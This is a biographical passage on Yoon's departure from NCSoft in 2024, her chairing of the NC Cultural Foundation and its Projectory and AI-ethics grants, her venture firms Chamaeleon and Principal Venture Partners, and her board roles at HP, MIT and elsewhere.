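Yoon gave up her posts at NCSoft in stages. On 8 January 2024 the company told staff in an internal notice that she was no longer chief strategy officer and that Kim Taek-heon was no longer chief publishing officer. The Asia Business Daily's *NC reorganizes around CBO* reported at the time that she remained chief executive of NC West Holdings. On 12 August she gave up that post too, and Kim Taek-heon lost the overseas offices he had been running.

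The Asia Business Daily's 2025 report on Yoon wrongly puts both of her exits in August 2024. Its own earlier coverage shows that she left the strategy post that January. Lee Jae-lim, in *NCsoft pares down founding family's influence with global reshuffle*, swaps the two relatives' old titles, calling Yoon the former publishing chief. It's less clear when she stopped being president. Reports in August 2024 still gave her that title, but by April 2025 she was described as a "former" president.

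The company was in trouble by then. Revenue had fallen by 31% in 2023, and operating profit by 75%, to 137.3 billion won. In the second quarter of 2024, the last before she left NC West, operating profit fell by another three-quarters from a year earlier, to 8.8 billion won. NCSoft finished 2024 with an operating loss of 109.2 billion won, its first full-year operating loss since going public. Khandelwal (2026), in *NCSoft eyes turnaround as Aion 2 lifts growth prospects*, blamed aging flagship games and new ones that failed to make up for them, which is close to what Yoon had told her Western staff five years earlier. The company returned to a small operating profit in 2025.

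Her departure was part of a broad shake-up. NCSoft had set up a committee in October 2023 to cut costs and improve how it made decisions. It then closed a subsidiary with about 70 employees, dropped a financial AI business, and brought in its first co-chief executive, Park Byung-moo, a lawyer who had run the investment firm VIG Partners. On 20 March 2024, NCSoft announced that Park would be responsible for strengthening the company's management and finding new sources of growth, while Kim would remain in charge of game development. Park took over NC West from Yoon in August.

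The company gave general reasons for the changes. In January an official cited "selection and concentration" in response to business conditions. NCSoft's announcement of 12 August 2024 described the changes abroad as a way to foster growth and strengthen each local office, and didn't name Yoon. These reasons don't show whether she chose to leave or Park wanted his own people in place, and the bad results make both plausible. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NC Executes Sudden Leadership Changes in Overseas Subsidiaries*, she was to withdraw from the overseas business and concentrate on chairing the NC Cultural Foundation.

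## The NC Cultural Foundation and the move to venture investing

Yoon was supposed to concentrate on the NC Cultural Foundation after August 2024. NCSoft set up the nonprofit in 2012 to organize its charitable work and, according to Digital Today's *NC Cultural Foundation opens Projectory youth creative space in Seongnam*, to mark the company's 15th anniversary. The foundation helps what it calls socially vulnerable groups, and much of its work is for children and teenagers.

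The foundation's money seems to come from NCSoft, which describes some of the grants as its own support, given through the foundation. It isn't clear how much Yoon had to spend or how many people her programs reached.

It's also unclear when she became chair. Korean press coverage identified her as chair by November 2022, but she may have held the post for years by then. MIT EECS and the World Economic Forum call her the foundation's founder. Their biographies share some nearly identical sentences, so they probably draw on the same text, and another MIT EECS profile calls her only its chairperson. Lee's *NC Cultural Foundation's 10th Anniversary, Emphasizing Future Generations and Creativity* and Digital Today both name NCSoft as the founder. As strategy chief, Yoon may well have proposed the foundation or shaped its plans, but the company established it.

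### Projectory

The foundation's best-known program is Projectory, a space in Seoul's Daehangno theater district where children work on creative projects. The name combines "project" and "laboratory". Kim Hyun-bin describes it in *NC Cultural Foundation Projectory to foster creative young minds* as a place where children can take on varied projects without fear of failing. Projectory grew out of a social contribution project that NCSoft began in 2017 for its 20th anniversary. The foundation started planning the space in 2018, with advice from outside experts, and had it running by August 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NCSoft Establishes ESG Management Committee*.

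Yoon's biographies say she oversaw Projectory's development. This is more plausible than the claim that she founded the foundation, since a chair would normally oversee such a project. The program has continued under her successor, with the foundation opening a second Projectory in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. Young people apply online and then attend a consultation. Those who come at least three times a month receive a certificate and can also use the original space in Seoul.

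### Ethics teaching at American universities

In 2020 the foundation began paying for work on AI ethics courses in the United States. In *NCSoft, the Core of ESG Management is 'AI Ethics'*, Lee writes that the foundation has supported Harvard, Stanford and MIT since that year. But Harvard seems to have joined later, because in March 2021 The Asia Business Daily listed only MIT and Stanford as recipients and reported that Harvard would follow.

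The grants paid for researchers to develop teaching material, which NCSoft said would be available free worldwide. The best-known model for such teaching is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which began in 2017, before the grants, and puts short ethics lessons inside ordinary computer science courses. Students learning to build a system that ranks job applicants, for example, might spend one class on what would make its rankings unfair. These lessons reach the many programmers who would never take a separate philosophy course on the same question.

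Yoon also led a series of discussions for the company with scholars in the field, one of whom predicted that ethics would become a core course in computer engineering, as The Asia Business Daily reported in June 2021. The environmental, social and governance committee she chaired had made AI ethics one of its four priorities. The grants therefore served the foundation's charitable purpose and helped the company meet a goal that Yoon was responsible for.

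### Communication aids and other programs

The foundation also runs MY AAC, an app for people who have difficulty speaking. AAC stands for augmentative and alternative communication, which covers any method that supplements or replaces speech, such as choosing pictures that a device reads aloud. NCSOFT's *ESG Playbook 2022* announced a new version for 2023 that would have more natural voices and be easier to use. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the NC Cultural Foundation developed and distributed such communication aids while Yoon was chair. It also sponsored the Special Olympics and worked with the United Nations' refugee and food agencies.

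Yoon's website lists four books she published in these years: *Laughing Peanut* (2021), *The Most Humane Future* (2022), *Push Play: Gaming for a Better World* (2024) and *Mosaic of Minds: Navigating the Coexistence of Artificial Intelligence and Humanity* (2024).

### A short spell after NCSoft

Yoon left the foundation less than eight months after NCSoft said she would focus on it. On 10 April 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that she had recently resigned and that Park Myung-jin, a foundation director, had succeeded her. The only reason it gave was her new work in venture capital.

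She seems to have begun that work before NCSoft made its statement. The Milken Institute's page for a May 2024 conference lists her as both president of NCSoft and founder of Principal Venture Partners (PVP), although the institute could have updated the page later. Private Equity International's *Principal Venture Partners overview* dates the opening of PVP's fund to September 2024, a month after she left NC West, and preparing a fund usually takes longer than that.

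Yoon's own account also points to an early start. In GamesBeat's *How humans reason different from AI and why that’s an investment opportunity*, she said in July 2026 that she had been in her new position for about two and a half years, which would put its start around January 2024, when she stopped being NCSoft's strategy chief. But she was speaking loosely, because in the same answer she said she had left NCSoft about three years earlier, a year too many. NCSoft may have meant only that the foundation would be her remaining job within the group. If so, its statement was accurate but left out what was probably her main plan.

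### Chamaeleon

Yoon had already started one venture capital firm, Chamaeleon, while she was at NCSoft. Venture capital firms use investors' money to buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will become valuable enough to make up for the rest. She founded Chamaeleon in 2021 with Nuno Gonçalves Pedro and Alexandre Santos, according to the financial website Zonebourse, and became a managing partner. She looked for consumer software, media and advanced technology companies, particularly those that combined AI with entertainment or social platforms.

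Chamaeleon also used software to search for investments. It says its system, Mantis, analyzes millions of companies, with thousands of data points on each.

Accounts differ on whether Chamaeleon was independent of NCSoft. On its home page, the firm describes itself as a partnership of three people who had long worked together, and doesn't mention NCSoft. The Milken Institute calls it NCSoft's corporate venture arm, which means that NCSoft used it to invest its own money in startups, often a way for a company to learn about technology it might use. Ritholtz (2026) described it the same way in *Transcript*, a podcast interview with Yoon. Yoon didn't object, and replied that a firm's objective depends on who provides the capital and that PVP didn't have to confine itself to entertainment and consumer businesses.

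Both descriptions can be right, because a company can put up most of the money for a fund that outside partners manage. That is the most likely arrangement here. Yoon's answer makes little sense unless NCSoft put money into Chamaeleon, but the firm had its own name and two founders from outside NCSoft's management. NCSOFT's *Q2 2024 Earnings Release* (2024) doesn't include Chamaeleon among the key subsidiaries, though that list may not be complete. Only the firm's ownership records could settle how much of it NCSoft owned, if any.

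Chamaeleon continued to invest after Yoon left NCSoft. DefiLlama, a database of cryptocurrency businesses, lists Chamaeleon among many investors in a $300 million round for the blockchain company Mysten Labs in September 2022, and in a $5 million round for the game company Spekter Games in June 2025. The biography on Yoon's website no longer mentions the firm, and it isn't clear when her role in it ended.

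### Principal Venture Partners

Yoon announced Principal Venture Partners (PVP) in December 2024 with a first fund of $100 million. She is its founder and managing partner. Three well-known AI specialists joined her: Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; Dawn Song, a leading researcher in computer security; and Jeremy Nixon, formerly of Google Brain. Nixon runs AGI House, a community of AI developers that works with PVP and helps it find new companies. F4 Fund's investor database profile, *Principal Venture Partners*, lists Rus and Song as venture partners, who usually help a firm find and assess companies without working there full time.

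PVP invests in what it calls AI-native companies, which design their products and organization around AI from the start. Yoon told Ritholtz that one way to identify them is to ask whether a company could do the same thing without AI. She also looks for businesses that will last even if today's models become obsolete. She favors suppliers of infrastructure that many other companies need, and specialized services that collect useful data as customers use them and improve with that data, which makes them harder to copy.

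In its launch announcement, Principal Venture Partners argued that older companies rarely succeed by adding a new technology to what they already do. As evidence, it incorrectly stated that most of the ten largest companies on the NASDAQ stock exchange started after broadband became available. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Broadcom and Costco were all in the top ten at the time, and all were in business before home broadband was common. Apple and Microsoft date from the 1970s, so they are good examples of older companies that adapted.

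One of the two investments in the announcement also fits the argument poorly. Laurel, which automates time tracking and billing for law and accounting firms, began as a time-tracking company. According to PVP, its newer AI features won it one of the four biggest accounting firms as a customer. This suggests that PVP uses the term "AI-native" loosely.

The other was Liquid AI, which builds language models using a type of neural network developed in Rus's research group at MIT. Rus also co-founded the company. The investment is an example of the access to research laboratories that PVP offers its investors, but it also means that one of the firm's partners had a personal interest in a company it backed.

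### The companies Yoon has backed

By July 2026 PVP had invested in more than 20 companies, at stages from seed to Series B. Seed funding is usually a startup's first substantial outside money, and by Series B a startup normally has a product and customers. If the $100 million were split evenly, each company would get less than $5 million, before the firm's fees. That could buy a meaningful share of a new startup but only a small share of an established one.

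F4 Fund's profile, last revised in August 2026, names several of them. Aalo Atomics is developing small nuclear reactors to power data centers, Upstage is a South Korean AI company, and Lambda rents out computing power for AI. The profile also lists HYPRLABS in robotics, Constella in security, the software company Operating Genes, and Infinity, an industrial company that PVP backed in April 2026. Lambda was founded in 2012, so it was no longer an early-stage startup when PVP began investing.

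Some of these companies have done well since. Upstage reached a valuation of $1 billion in April 2026, and in July Aalo achieved a sustained nuclear chain reaction in a commercial-scale reactor. Laurel raised $100 million from other investors. But PVP profits from a high valuation only when it can sell its shares, and nobody outside the firm can calculate its gains without knowing what it paid for them. Venture funds typically run for about ten years, so it's too early to judge this one.

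Yoon's website gives more prominence to three other companies, Together AI, Cartesia and Sesame. Together AI provides computing power and tools for running AI models, Cartesia makes voice models, and Sesame is developing AI characters that people can talk to. She told Ritholtz that she chose Sesame partly because her years in games had taught her how much a few well-made features matter to users. Of her known investments, Sesame is the most similar to 1mm, her phone character at SK Telecom. F4 Fund's selection from PVP's portfolio includes none of the three, so Yoon may have backed some of them personally or through Chamaeleon.

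### Law degree, university posts and the HP board

Yoon earned a law degree (Juris Doctor) from Santa Clara University in California. GamesBeat reports that she earned it during the pandemic, while she was still an executive at NCSoft. MIT EECS listed the degree among her qualifications when it announced her visiting post for 2023-24, in which she advised the dean of engineering on new programs and support for entrepreneurs.

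Her most important role at MIT is as a member of the MIT Corporation, its board of trustees. She had joined by 2023, when she chaired its governance and nominations committee. She was also one of the first members of the advisory council at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

HP appointed Yoon to its board of directors on 6 February 2025, effective immediately, citing her knowledge of AI and international business (HP, 2025). A public company's directors appoint its chief executive and oversee its strategy, but don't run it from day to day. In April 2026 she visited HP's startup incubator in Seoul as a board member.

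| Post | Known dates | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, advisory council | Inaugural member | Current |
| MIT Corporation, member | By 2023 | Current |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trustee | By 2023 | Current |
| MIT School of Engineering, visiting innovation scholar | 2023-24 | Ended |
| HP, director | From 6 February 2025 | Current |

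Yoon's website still listed all four current posts in November 2026, and other sources from that year support this. Stanford's institute included her on its council page in June, GamesBeat reported her HP and MIT roles in July, and the Council of Korean Americans identified her as a Carnegie trustee in September. Stanford's page also lists her as a trustee of San Francisco's Asian Art Museum. Her earlier visiting fellowship at RAND, an American policy research organization, has ended.
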